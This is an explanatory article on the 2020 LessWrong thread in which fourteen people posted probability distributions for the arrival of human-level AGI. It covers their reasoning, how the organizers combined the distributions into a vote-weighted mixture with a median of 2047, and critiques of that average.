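# The 2020 LessWrong AI timelines forecasting thread

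## How the thread began and how it worked (August 2020)

In August 2020, Amanda Ngo, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Pace posted *Forecasting Thread* on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and the risks of AI. They asked users to draw probability distributions for when artificial intelligence would match human abilities ("human-level AGI") and post them as comments. Fourteen people did, and the organizers combined their distributions into one, with a median of June 20, 2047.

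AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches humans across most tasks, though the organizers let each forecaster define it. A person's "timeline" is their probability distribution over when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. Ngo worked at Ought, the nonprofit that built Elicit, which people used to draw their distributions. Pace helped run LessWrong, and Kokotajlo was a researcher on AI risk.

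### GPT-3 and Alex Irpan's new dates

OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model, a few months earlier. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2 the year before. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next fragment of text, but people with early access found that it could do many other tasks when given a suitably worded prompt. In July, the developer Sharif Shameem showed it turning a plain description of a web page layout into working code.

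On August 18, 2020, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan published *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, which revised a forecast he had made five years before.

| Chance that AGI has arrived | Irpan's 2015 forecast | Irpan's 2020 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Irpan defined AGI as a system that at least matches humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. He admitted that he chose the particular years by gut feeling, so his reasons help explain the direction of the change but much less its size. He moved the years closer again in 2024.

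Irpan's forecast changed partly because he had become more uncertain. Machine learning had surprised him more often than he thought normal, and in both directions. Unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabeled data, had improved much faster than he expected, while transfer learning, the reuse of what a system has learned on one task for another, had improved more slowly. He widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35 by moving the 10% date ten years earlier and leaving the 90% date unchanged.

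Irpan also decided that he had overlooked future improvements in tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had suggested in an essay that researchers were making this mistake when they saw how hard it was to get anything working with current tools and assumed it would stay that hard. Improvements in software libraries, data handling and debugging multiply one another, so ten separate gains of 1.26 times each produce a tenfold gain. Ten specialists may find those smaller gains more easily than anyone finds a single tenfold breakthrough.

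The successes of 2015 depended mostly on hand-labeled data, and Irpan had expected the work of labeling to hold the field back. He estimated from two published studies of how models scale that a model ten times larger needs between 4 and 50 times as much data, which soon becomes more than people can label. GPT-3 had learned from web text that no one had checked sentence by sentence, which suggested that messy data might be enough.

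Finally, Irpan gave more weight to computing power. In 2015 he had attributed half of future progress to it and half to better algorithms; he now put the split at 65 to 35. This shortens a timeline because consumers all over the world pay for faster chips, while the supply of ideas depends on the size of the research community. Language models had kept improving through a hundredfold increase in size, and he saw no good reason to be confident that another hundredfold increase would make no qualitative difference. He had changed his dates before people began playing with GPT-3, and he pointed out that it could attend to only a fixed length of text and had no notion of intent.

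### From a comment to a thread

Someone posted a link to Irpan's essay on LessWrong, where one reader found it odd to give AGI a 10% chance over the next 15 years and then 40% over the following 10. The yearly probability would rise sixfold in 2035, from about two thirds of a percentage point to four points, which implies fairly firm views about how the next two decades will go. The reader thought the first 15 years deserved substantially more than 10%. Another commenter argued that 10% by 2035 also looked low if computing power drives 65% of progress, a dollar buys 20 to 100 times as much computing power by then, and training budgets grow a thousandfold.

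Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, who posted as jungofthewon, plotted Irpan's forecast in Elicit and replied that the problem was "a lot more obvious" in the picture. Another reader then noticed that the 2015 forecast was even stranger, with 40% of the probability in the five years from 2045 to 2050. Irpan had noticed this too, and had spread the new numbers out partly for that reason. One commenter guessed that a substantial fraction of people would revise their timelines if they saw them plotted.

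Kokotajlo wrote that he would start a thread for such pictures if nobody else did, and attached his own distribution, which still had the wrong label because he could not work out how to rename it. Pace asked him to draft a question post and share it for edits before they published it. Kokotajlo then asked Ought's staff how to use Elicit, and Ngo became the third organizer. A few weeks later, in *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, Ngo (2020) named Irpan's update as the inspiration, along with the hypothesis that people would forecast better if they could see and compare one another's timelines. The exchange under Irpan's essay supports this hypothesis only a little, since the first reader had noticed the jump in 2035 from the numbers alone, though the drawing did help with the worse jump in the older forecast.

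### What Ought wanted from forecasting

Ought was a research nonprofit that looked for ways to train machine learning systems on questions whose answers are hard to check against the facts. Until the end of 2019, it ran experiments on what it called factored evaluation, in which people split the task of judging an answer into small parts. Ought (2020) wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it then built Elicit and turned to judgmental forecasting.

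The term covers forecasts that rest on intuition and qualitative beliefs rather than statistical extrapolation from past data. Ought explained its interest in them that October in *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), which gives the arrival of transformative technology as one example of a question with too little data for a statistical model. Training a machine to answer such questions is also hard. Imitation learning, in which a system copies examples of human work, probably will not take the system far beyond human ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, needs quick feedback, and a forecast about the 2040s provides none for decades.

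Ought planned to have people write out the steps of their reasoning, and then to automate those steps a few at a time while users checked the machine's suggestions. A user who could not evaluate a whole forecast might still be able to evaluate its parts. Ought hoped that this would be useful in itself and would also be practice for the larger AI safety problem of handing difficult thinking to machines without losing control of the machines' goals.

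Almost none of the automation existed in August 2020. People did most of the work, and Elicit stored their notes, did the arithmetic and drew the curves. Ought was looking for people to use it. In *Delegate a forecast* (2020), its staff had offered to spend up to an hour on each forecasting question that strangers sent them until August 3. They were also running a competition on LessWrong around a forecast by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Ought's *Introducing Elicit* offered users of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts on precisely worded questions, a way to state a few beliefs and have software fit a curve through them. The thread suited Ought's efforts well because participants publicly attached numbers to their assumptions. Ought soon moved on from forecasting. By December, jungofthewon (2020) was inviting people to try a different kind of Elicit in *Beta test GPT-3 based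 research assistant*, and the tool later became an assistant for reviewing scientific literature.

### Drawing a distribution

The organizers asked that every answer to the post be a forecast. For "extra credit", participants could explain their forecast, or add the distribution of someone they disagreed with and speculate about where they disagreed. Irpan's two forecasts served as the example, with the 2015 curve in green and the 2020 curve in orange.

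Participants entered their forecasts in Elicit by filling in rows called bins, each with a minimum date, a maximum date and a probability. Somebody who thought there was a 50% chance of AGI before 2050 could leave the minimum blank, enter 2050 as the maximum and type 50%. The graph ran from January 1, 2021 to January 1, 2100, and separate buttons let participants assign probability outside that range. The probability after 2100 included the possibility that AGI never arrives, so readers can't tell how much of a 20% "after 2100" forecast was for a later date, such as 2130, and how much was for never.

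The bins did not have to cover the whole range, and they could overlap or even contradict one another. Elicit fitted a curve to them as well as it could, then displayed beliefs that the curve implied but the user had not entered. One participant's implied beliefs included a median of April 13, 2046 and a most likely date of March 27, 2034, which was 6.9 times as likely as May 29, 2099. Ought intended people to adjust their bins repeatedly, checking the curve again each time, until the implied beliefs looked right.

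Once satisfied with their distribution, participants saved a "snapshot", a copy at a fixed web address, and pasted the link into a LessWrong comment, usually with a screenshot. Anyone could import another person's snapshot and overlay it on their own curve. Participants who refreshed the page before copying the link lost the link, and Ngo noticed that one person had posted a link to the blank starting distribution.

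The curve fitting also changed the shape of some forecasts. Ethan Perez, one of the forecasters, had meant to spread part of his probability evenly across the century, but found that Elicit's smoothing made it tail off. Another commenter suspected that a thin tail on someone's graph came from using too few bins. Small bumps and slopes in the curves are therefore weak evidence of what forecasters believed, and the bins and written comments are a better guide.

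### Reading the curves

Most participants posted density curves, in which the height at a given date shows how much probability falls around that date. The chance that AGI arrives within some interval is the area under the curve over that interval, as Ngo (username amandango) explained to a reader of a later thread. A cumulative curve instead shows the total probability up to each date, so it never falls.

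Suppose a forecaster fills in four bins and spreads the probability evenly within each.

| Interval | Probability | Points per year | Cumulative total at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2030 | 10% | 1.1 | 10% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 35% | 3.5 | 45% |
| 2040 to 2100 | 30% | 0.5 | 75% |
| After 2100, or never | 25% | | 100% |

The density is highest in the 2030s, so the most likely date, or mode, falls there. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. The total probability is 45% in 2040 and grows by half a percentage point a year after that, so it reaches 50% in 2050, which is the median. If the forecaster becomes more doubtful and shifts ten points from the third bin to the last, the median moves to 2055 but the mode stays the same.

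Readers who glance at a density curve mostly see the peak. One commenter on the thread complained about this and asked for cumulative curves, which let readers find the probability of an interval by subtracting the curve's height at the start from its height at the end. The organizers added a cumulative version of the comparison between the most popular forecasts.

### An undefined question

The post never defined "human-level AGI", and several readers objected. One did not know what the phrase meant or why people should predict when somebody would first switch on such a system. This reader thought AI matters because it speeds up science, technology and the economy, so it would be better to ask when worldwide economic growth will reach 30% a year.

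Another argument came from an old LessWrong text on the virtues of rationality. If a quantity turns out to be 42, the guesses "between 1 and 100" and "between 40 and 50" are both right, but the second is riskier and more informative. One of Metaculus's existing AGI questions was an example of precision. It required a single system that could pass a demanding form of the Turing test, score at least 90% on a set of language puzzles, do well on the SAT from images of the exam pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

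jungofthewon agreed with most of this and still defended the loose question. Making forecasting easier was an equally good goal, Byun wrote, and might make combined forecasts more accurate in the long run. A highly specific question keeps some people from answering at all, and much of the value of a public forecast lies in the conversation that follows it. Whoever fixes a definition also fixes a set of assumptions early, before anyone has heard why other people define AGI differently.

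Precise definitions also cause problems, as Irpan's had already shown. A commenter on his essay observed that two centuries ago most human work was farming, that machines have since taken over more than 95% of it, and that nobody would call the result AGI. Because work changes as machines take it over, it is hard to say what the 95% should be a percentage of. The Metaculus criteria could be checked, but they differ considerably from what most people mean by AGI, and one commenter on that site's forecasts doubted that many forecasters had read the details.

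Ngo concluded afterwards that "vaguely defining the question worked surprisingly well", because it brought out disagreements about what AGI is that a fixed definition would have hidden. That seems true of the discussion, but Byun's hope that the combined forecasts would be accurate is harder to defend, because averaging cancels people's errors only when they are estimating the same thing. A reader of Ngo's essay thought the numbers were meaningless, because "AGI" could mean a collection of systems that could replace most menial jobs with better than even success, or one system able to do everything any human can, without direct training and at no marginal cost. Ngo did not call the numbers meaningless, but published the combined dates "mostly for curiosity's sake" and proposed that forecasters next try to agree on the most useful interpretation of the question.

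## What the participants forecast, and their reasons

The forecasters disagreed most about whether researchers could reach AGI with existing methods. Those who thought this fairly likely concentrated probability in the 2020s or 2030s. Those who expected AGI to require new ideas had little evidence about when those ideas would come, and most spread their probability over many decades.

### Scaling existing methods

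Ethan Perez, a machine learning researcher, combined two distributions. He gave 25% to "prosaic AGI", which researchers would reach by scaling up and combining existing techniques, and 75% to AGI that needs several fundamental breakthroughs. He defined AGI roughly as Metaculus did, as a single model that can "see, talk, act, and reason". He divided the prosaic route into three stages.

| Stage | Chance that it works | Time needed | Median time |
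|---|---|---|---|
| A language model with human-level language ability | 3/4 | 1.5 to 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Adding vision | 2/3 | 2 to 6 more years | 4 years |
| Adding useful action, such as navigating web pages | 1/2 | 0 to 6 more years | 2 years |

All three stages have to work, so he multiplied their chances and got 1/4 (3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2). The median times add up to 8.5 years, which gives his median of 2029 for this route. Adding up the shortest times and the longest times gives his range of 2024 to 2037. This probably makes the range too wide, since all three stages would have to go unusually fast, or all three unusually slowly.

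For the first stage, Perez thought a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 was feasible, but that beyond that size, moving data between chips would become a serious obstacle. Modeling tricks such as "mixture of experts", in which each input passes through only part of the network, might provide another factor of 100. Vision would take longer because developers would probably have to train the visual and language parts together, which is expensive and leaves fewer groups able to contribute. He expected action to come quickly if a strong model could follow instructions from a few examples, as GPT-3 did with text.

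Perez saw no good way to predict breakthroughs, so he spread most of the other 75% evenly up to 2100. He first put 5% after 2100, then raised it to 15% when the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave commented on his forecast. He assigned a third of that to never finding the right ideas, a third to finding them but lacking the computing power, and a third to account for unforeseen delays and the opinion of several leading researchers that AGI was very far off. Gleave also suggested that breakthroughs should become rarer over time, because people find the easiest ideas first. Perez agreed that including this would improve the forecast, as would allowing for growth in funding and in the number of researchers.

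One reader found the sharp peak in Perez's curve suspicious. Perez had fitted a 25% probability into about 13 years, which added nearly two percentage points a year to the 0.8 points a year from breakthroughs. He defended the narrow window by arguing that if scaling had not worked by the end of it, scaling had probably run into a limit. His description implies a median of about 2054, but Ought's staff, replying to him under *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, put the median of his posted curve at 2046. Elicit's smoothing probably explains the difference.

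Kokotajlo wrote that his reasoning was basically Perez's, with 30% on the prosaic route. He thought that if 100,000 times more computing power were enough for transformative AI, it would probably arrive within about five years. Transformative AI means AI with a very large economic or social effect, whether or not it resembles a human mind. His median was near the end of 2034, and he put 39% of his probability before 2030.

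Pace described his own forecast as Kokotajlo's "plus planning fallacy", the habit of underestimating how long projects take. Even if existing methods were right, he thought, AGI might need an undertaking like the Large Hadron Collider, and people are not very good at coordinating those. Kokotajlo answered by asking how much more computing power AGI would need:

- With fewer than five orders of magnitude, developers could get there by spending more on hardware that already existed.
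- With more than seven, they would have to wait for new ideas.
- With five to seven, they would use up the existing hardware and then need the kind of huge project Pace had in mind.

He called the last case a "knife edge" because it covers a narrow band, then conceded that it was probably about as likely as the first. He also thought ten years was long enough for a huge project, and he put plenty of probability around 2030. The argument shows what the two men disagreed about, but it replaces a guess about dates with a guess about computing power, uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

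Another reader asked whether Kokotajlo really thought AGI was unlikely to arrive after 2040 if it hadn't arrived by then. Kokotajlo read a chance of about 30% off his graph and thought it was about right, since by then research might have stagnated or a war might have derailed it. That figure doesn't fit his other numbers. He put 15% of his probability after 2100, so a 30% chance would require at least 79% to fall before 2040, with 29 points of that in the five years after his median.

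A self-described non-expert also expected scaling to account for most of the progress, but wanted to add a memory that lets a model keep learning throughout its lifetime. They also wanted the model to be able to keep running after it answers, so that it can review and revise its output as a person does when writing a paragraph.

### Base rates

A forecaster with the username datscilly relied mostly on the outside view, which means forecasting from base rates. The inside view starts from a model of how AGI would come about, such as Perez's stages. datscilly assumed that something has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and counted from the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field. By 2020 the field had gone 64 years without AGI, so the rule gives a 50% chance of at least 64 more years without it.

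The rest of the distribution follows if 2020 is equally likely to fall at any point in the whole span between 1956 and AGI. For AGI to be still missing after t more years, the span must be longer than 64 + t years, so the 64 years already past must make up less than 64/(64 + t) of it. Every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which means that

P(still no AGI after t more years) = 64/(64 + t).

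The probability that AGI has not arrived falls to 3/4 after 21.3 years (late 2041), 1/2 after 64 years (2084) and 1/4 after 192 years (2212). It is still 11% after 500 years. datscilly gave about a 10% chance to AGI taking at least that long, and so saw no need to adjust separately for the possibility that it never arrives.

datscilly combined this with a second estimate, for the case in which current machine learning scales to AGI. Timing that from the burst of research that began in 2012 or 2013 gave a 50% chance of a date between 2028 and 2045. The target was again Metaculus's criteria.

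One reader noticed that the forecast gave more probability to the next year, or the next few seconds, than to any later period of the same length. The 1956 rule alone gives 1.5% to the first year and 7% to the first five. The reader thought people knew enough about AI in 2020 to consider such early dates less likely, and suggested a curve that rises to a peak before it declines.

Another commenter relayed the idea of counting researcher-years instead of calendar years. Most AI research had happened in the previous decade, so the field would match all its past work much sooner than 2084. For example, if the number of researchers had always doubled every seven years and kept doing so, the next seven years would contain as much work as all the years before them. Gwern joked that, because the field was growing exponentially, most researchers who ever lived would belong to the final generation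 before AGI, so researchers should always expect AGI in about 20 years.

The commenter who raised researcher-years doubted that either version made sense, because the same rule would imply that the field was halfway to a rat's brain, a human's brain and a vast superintelligence all at the same time. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the method, since a forecast of AGI should depend on what AGI is.

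Nuño Sempere, another forecaster, started from datscilly's distribution because it used the most straightforward historical base rate. He then moved some probability from the next five years to later dates, since even Kokotajlo's curve didn't peak until around 2025, and smoothed the result. This addresses the first objection but doesn't change the choice of 1956. Sempere thought the other forecasts had peaks that were too sharp and tails that were too short, because AI had gone through long slumps before and could again. He also complained that some forecasters seemed to have one big idea each.

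### Missing pieces and delays

Sammy Martin, who posted as SDM, counted only an agent that could plan toward a goal and carry out the plan. If separate AI services came to do most economically useful work, but none had broad competence, he would say that AGI had never arrived. He worked from a list of missing capabilities by the computer scientist Stuart Russell:

- human-like language comprehension
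- cumulative learning, which builds on what the system has already learned
- discovering new kinds of action
- managing its own mental activity

Martin added efficient search and visual perception, two abilities he imagined a similar list would have included in 1960. Machines had the first by around the 1980s and the second by 2015, and he supposed that they would have language by 2025. It seemed odd to him that machines would gain the remaining abilities within a decade when progress so far had taken about six decades. If the pace had doubled, the rest would take three more decades, so his forecast had a broad peak around 2050. He gave a 5% chance of AGI before 2030, and a 15% chance that people would choose to build other kinds of AI or that a disaster would stop them from building any.

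Kokotajlo objected that other trends pointed to a much earlier date. He extrapolated the growth of language models to a GPT-5 within three years that would be 1,000 times larger and match humans at almost all text-based tasks. Martin replied that such a model would be transformative but would not be AGI unless planning also emerged from it, which he saw no reason to expect. They disagreed partly about what counts as AGI and partly about what a larger language model would be able to do.

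Pace posted a forecast early on to get things going, and soon replaced it.

| Pace's scenario | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Current methods lead to AGI fairly directly | 10% | 20%, within 15 years |
| AGI comes later, after more work | 60%, within about 50 years | 55% from 2035 to 2070, and 10% from 2070 to 2100 |
| No AGI until after 2100 | 30% | 15% |

The 30% was for a stable world in which nobody could build AGI alone and people took as long as they needed to make it safe. A reader, Adele Lopez, called this "wildly optimistic", and Pace agreed. His new 15% covered both that outcome and a collapse of civilization or another catastrophe that ended AI research. He also doubled the chance that current methods would be enough.

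Another participant used similar scenarios and estimated how much five more hours of thought might change their probabilities. They gave 5% to current techniques, which could change to anywhere from 1% to 25%, and 50% to current techniques plus some new insights, which could change to anywhere from 20% to 80%. Few of the other forecasters said how firm their probabilities were.

Matthew Barnett forecast the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress. He gave a 5% chance that it would come by September 2029, 25% by January 2049 and 50% by January 2079, with a 39% chance that it would come after 2100. He thought others underestimated the work of turning expensive, impressive demonstrations into real economic performance. He also expected a few essential tasks to be very hard to automate and to hold back everything that depended on them. In *Updating my AI timelines*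 (2022), Barnett moved his median to about 2047.

Rohin Shah chose to forecast transformative AI because he did not know what the others meant by AGI. He admitted that his own target was still fuzzy, since it could mean either when developers finish training the model or when its economic effects later become plain. He leaned toward the first, which Barnett's argument about deployment would hardly affect. Shah took the output of a quantitative model and adjusted it slightly for factors the model left out. In later notes, he compared his views with the "bio anchors" work in Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which uses the human brain to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need.

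Mati Roy used the strictest definition, requiring an AI better at every task than any human living in 2020. Roy gave a 52% chance that this would never happen, mostly because humanity might go extinct or someone might stop simulating it. Roy put another 26% on dates after 2100, 1% on it having already happened, and the remaining 21% on the rest of the century.

### Physical limits

Tim Dettmers, who worked on training very large language models, believed that AGI was physically impossible on classical computers. To count as AGI, he required a system to make no "silly" mistakes and respond as a competent human would. He thought that intelligence depended on computing power, and that chips would fall far short of the brain because engineers cannot build parts smaller than atoms, a given area can shed only so much heat, and smaller circuits have more defects. He expected chips to reach these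 limits within a couple of years, leaving room for perhaps a hundredfold improvement.

He thought using more chips would not solve the problem, because they have to exchange data and signals cannot travel faster than light. Even in 2020, doubling the number of chips sometimes doubled the training time. The remaining option was quantum computers, which he expected to overtake classical machines in 2035 and be enormously more powerful by 2037 if the overhead of correcting their errors grew slowly enough. He therefore gave his forecast a peak in those years and, at a friend's suggestion, moved the remaining probability past 2100 to stand for "never". He would have roughly agreed with Perez if AGI could make stupid mistakes and only had to beat humans on average.

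The commenter Veedrac thought people were "hugely underestimating" the room for growth. Veedrac agreed that moving data was the main difficulty but attributed this to current technology rather than physics. $40,000 would buy 350 terabytes of solid-state storage, enough for an enormous model, but the whole array would deliver data only about as fast as a single leading chip read its own 40 gigabytes of memory. New kinds of memory, stacked chips and optical connections could help, as could networks that use only some of their parameters at a time. Veedrac found it plausible that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build a model ten million times the size of GPT-3 within 15 years.

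Veedrac answered the point about the speed of light with a thought experiment. A signal takes about five milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next. Light travels 1,500 kilometers in that time, which is close to the radius of the Moon, so a computer as big as the Moon could pass signals between its parts about as quickly as a brain does. This is a good reply about light, but it doesn't address heat or cost. Another forecaster, ChosunOne, argued that a brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb, so a data center could be far less efficient than a brain and still have enough energy.

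### The proposed bet

One commenter suggested that Kokotajlo and Martin bet on whether AGI would arrive before 2030, the earliest date for which their forecasts differed substantially. Kokotajlo put the probability at 39% and Martin at 5%. With stakes based on the average, 22%, Martin would pay $78 if AGI arrived before then, and Kokotajlo would pay $22 if it did not.

By his own probabilities, each man could expect to gain $17:

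- Kokotajlo: 0.39 × $78 − 0.61 × $22 = $17
- Martin: 0.95 × $22 − 0.05 × $78 = $17

Kokotajlo said that if he won, he would either not be around to collect or have much less need for money. To him the offer was a 61% chance of paying $22 and a 39% chance of getting nothing, an expected loss of about $13. He already had a bet of this kind, at ten to one, for which Jonas Vollmer had agreed to lend him the possible winnings in advance. If Kokotajlo lost, he would repay the loan with interest in 2030, and if he won, the other bettor would repay it. Even this was little better than an expensive loan, since he would avoid repaying it only if he won, and by then he would no longer care about money.

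Anyone who expects AGI to arrive soon and change everything has this difficulty, so their refusal to bet is weak evidence that they don't believe their forecast. Martin didn't have this difficulty and said he would take the bet. He wrote that if he lost, he would be "far too excited/terrified/dead to worry".

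## The combined forecast and the first analyses of it

The combined distribution, which the organizers last updated on September 1, 2020, had a median of June 20, 2047 and a most likely date of November 2, 2033. It gave about a 30% probability to AGI arriving before 2036, and about a fifth to AGI arriving after 2100 or never.

The individual medians ranged from June 25, 2030 to some time after 2100. Ngo did not name the participant with the earliest median. The most likely candidate is someone who wrote a month later that AGI would most likely come around 2030, give or take five years, and linked to their forecast in the August thread. Kokotajlo's median was later, near the end of 2034. Mati Roy's median was after 2100, since he put a 78% probability on AGI arriving after that year or never.

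### How the organizers combined the forecasts

LessWrong readers vote on comments, and the organizers used the votes as weights. The result is a mixture, a weighted average of several people's distributions, taken date by date. If forecaster *i* received *vᵢ* votes and gave a probability *Fᵢ(t)* that AGI would arrive by date *t*, the combined probability is

F(t) = [v₁F₁(t) + v₂F₂(t) + … + v₁₄F₁₄(t)] / (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₄).

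Suppose three forecasters give AGI a 50%, 20% and 5% chance of arriving by 2036, and their comments have 3, 2 and 1 votes. The vote-weighted mixture gives (3 × 50% + 2 × 20% + 1 × 5%)/6 = 32.5%. Equal weights would give 25%.

The peak comes almost 14 years before the median because the forecasters who expected scaling to work concentrated their probability in the same few years, while most of the others spread theirs over many decades. Based on the rounded figures, the combined forecast has about 2 percentage points a year from 2021 to 2036, about 1.7 points a year from then until the median, and less than 0.6 points a year for the rest of the century. The fifth of the probability that falls after 2100 also makes the median later without moving the peak. Counting only the cases where AGI arrives by 2100, the median would be around 2041.

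### Problems with the average

The forecasters were not all predicting the same event. Dettmers, for example, would have roughly agreed with Perez under a looser definition of AGI. Much of the gap between their curves therefore comes from the definition, but in the combined forecast it looks like uncertainty about dates. A commenter under *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* pointed to Metaculus's forecast for transformative economic growth, which had a median of 2093, 46 years later than the thread's. Metaculus's median then jumped to 2189 within about a week.

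Participants were also self-selected. People who think AGI is very far off have less reason to spend time drawing a probability curve for its arrival, so the thread probably attracted people who expect AGI sooner than AI researchers in general do.

The votes only measure how much readers liked each comment. A reader might vote for technical detail, clear reasoning or a conclusion they already held, and early comments had more time to receive votes. Forecasters' records on other questions might have been better weights than votes. Sempere said he would take Kokotajlo's dates more seriously if Kokotajlo was a "superforecaster", someone with an unusually accurate record, and Kokotajlo replied that he was not one.

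Finally, the forecasts were not independent. Sempere started from datscilly's distribution, so the choice of 1956 as a starting date entered the mixture twice. Another participant said that other people's comments, especially Dettmers's, had influenced their quick estimate. Averaging works best when people make different mistakes. If the errors of 14 equally good forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as the average of two independent forecasters. After finishing his curve, Sempere noticed that it resembled the mixture at the time, but this only weakly confirms either one because he had used some of the same forecasts.

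As a partial remedy, Perez suggested that each participant post one distribution before seeing anyone else's and another afterwards, so that readers could tell how much people had changed their forecasts. The thread did not work this way. The combined dates, which Ngo shared mostly out of curiosity, are a reasonable summary of what the thread's more popular commenters believed, but poor evidence about when AGI will arrive.

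### Ngo's reflections

In *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, Ngo listed the assumptions behind the forecasts and the dates people attached to them. For each assumption, Ngo took the median starting date and the median ending date.

| Assumption | Typical dates | Versions that forecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm is enough | 2023 to 2033 | Larger successors to GPT-3, with or without further improvements |
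| AGI needs a paradigm shift | 2035 to 2060 | Fundamental breakthroughs, quantum computing or some other new approach |
| AGI comes very late or never | After 2100 | People decide not to build it, it proves too hard, or a catastrophe prevents it |

Arguments from base rates formed a separate group because they don't depend on how AGI comes about. The ranges are less informative than they look, since they have no probabilities attached and the gap between 2033 and 2035 is an artifact of the method. The mixture's most likely date falls in that gap, probably because the curves from people who expected scaling to work had not yet tailed off when the curves from people who expected a paradigm shift began to rise.

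Most participants had invented their own structure from scratch, and Ngo proposed that future forecasters start from these groups instead. They would give each assumption a probability, draw a distribution for the case in which it holds, and add up the weighted distributions:

P(AGI by t) = P(scaling works) × P(AGI by t if scaling works) + P(a shift is needed) × P(AGI by t if a shift is needed) + P(something stops us) × P(AGI by t if something stops us).

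This makes it easier to find where two people disagree. Kokotajlo gave the scaling route 30%, only five points more than Perez, but his median was more than a decade earlier. Even if he had placed all 30 points before the end of 2034, he would have needed another 20 from other routes to reach 50% by then. Perez spread the probability of breakthroughs evenly over time, which put only about 11 points in the same years. So they probably disagreed mostly about how soon AGI could come by other routes, although they had argued mainly about scaling.

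Ngo also thought a standard template was valuable. When people predict AGI informally, they tend to choose their own intervals and say things like "30% by 2035" or "highly likely by 2100", which are hard to compare. With full distributions, anyone can calculate how much two people disagree about any period. A commenter had used this method to find the terms of the bet between Kokotajlo and Martin, and Ought later published a program that proposed bets from any two Elicit distributions. But people can use the same template and still forecast different events.

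### Who changed their minds

Only Pace and Perez revised their forecasts in the comments, though Ngo knew of several other people who had changed their minds elsewhere. Pace revised his partly because he had accidentally put some of his probability between 2080 and 2100 instead of after 2100. Kokotajlo first wrote that others could probably persuade him fairly easily, but three days later he added that he had thought about the subject a fair amount and mostly expected small changes.

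Ngo gave several reasons for the changes, based on conversations and on what people had written. Because participants had usually tied each probability to an assumption, readers could object to one number instead of a whole forecast, as Adele Lopez did with Pace's 30% for a stable world. The pictures made sharp peaks easy to spot and showed people whether they were much more or less certain than everyone else. People could also learn from how many others held a view, as when someone who had dismissed reaching AGI by scaling GPT-3 saw that several others gave it a substantial probability.

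These explanations are plausible, but Ngo had no words-only discussion to compare with this one. Pace and Perez both revised their forecasts after written criticism, and they might have received that criticism without the graphs.

### Combining Perez's forecast with datscilly's

Perez commented under Ngo's essay that he would have changed his forecast more if Elicit had made it easy to average distributions. He wanted to replace his even spread for breakthroughs with datscilly's forecast from base rates. Ought's staff replied with a notebook, a program that runs in a web browser, which could do this. They combined three parts:

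- 25% for Perez's distribution for prosaic AGI
- 60% for datscilly's distribution before 2100
- 15% for AGI after 2100 or never

They removed the part of datscilly's distribution that fell after 2100, since the last 15% already covered those dates, and scaled the rest up to 100%. The combined forecast had a median of 2040, six years earlier than that of the curve Perez had posted.

The 1956 rule on its own is enough to show why the date moved. It gives a 24% chance of AGI by 2040 and 56% by 2100, so about 43% of its probability before 2100 falls in the first 20 years. Perez's prosaic AGI would have arrived by 2040 if it was going to arrive at all, which gives

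0.25 + 0.60 × 0.43 = 0.51.

An even spread from 2020 to 2100 puts only a quarter of its probability in the first 20 years, and the total by 2040 is then 40%.

| How the 60% is spread before 2100 | Median |
|---|---|
| Evenly, as Perez described it | About 2054 |
| Tailing off, as in the curve Perez posted | 2046 |
| As in datscilly's forecast | 2040 |

The six-year change understates how far the new forecast was from the one Perez had described, because Elicit's smoothing had already made his posted median too early. The notebook also plotted his original forecast without the smoothing. When he saw the flat line he had asked for, he found it slightly odd that it never declined and rather arbitrary that it stopped at 2100. He decided that datscilly's curve was a better choice and that the combination represented his beliefs more accurately.

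Perez then worried that the new forecast counted some routes to AGI twice. His 60% was for worlds in which existing methods fail and AGI needs breakthroughs, whereas datscilly's forecast covered every route, including scaling existing methods. If a quarter of datscilly's probability before 2100 was for scaling, the combination would give scaling 25% plus a quarter of 60%, or 40% in total, although Perez believed 25%. To avoid this, he would have needed datscilly's forecast for the case in which scaling fails, which would probably have put the median later than 2040. An ordinary average of the two complete forecasts avoids this problem because each covers every route.

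### Comparison with Holden Karnofsky's forecast

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, published a forecast for transformative AI on his blog. A commenter entered it in Elicit and compared it with the thread's combined forecast. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, one of Karnofsky's main sources, provides a useful third forecast for comparison.

| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | Median | Chance after 2100 or never |
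|---|---|---|---|
| The thread's mixture | About 30% | 2047 | About 1/5 |
| Karnofsky | More than 10% | About 2060 | About 1/3 |
| Cotra's best guess | 18% | 2050 | About 1/5 |

The mixture is close to Cotra's best guess except in the early years, where it has considerably more probability. Its probability by 2036 is still within the 2% to 45% range that Cotra considered defensible. The commenter entered Karnofsky's "more than 10%" as exactly 10%, which probably exaggerates his difference from the thread slightly. Karnofsky was forecasting AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", in particular by automating the work that speeds up science and technology. Some of the thread's forecasters used a stricter test, so the difference in medians may understate how much more cautious he was.

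### The follow-up threads

In September 2020, Ngo started a second thread about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. By September 26, eight people had posted distributions. The average of these distributions gave a 19.3% chance of such a catastrophe before 2120, with the highest risk in 2040.

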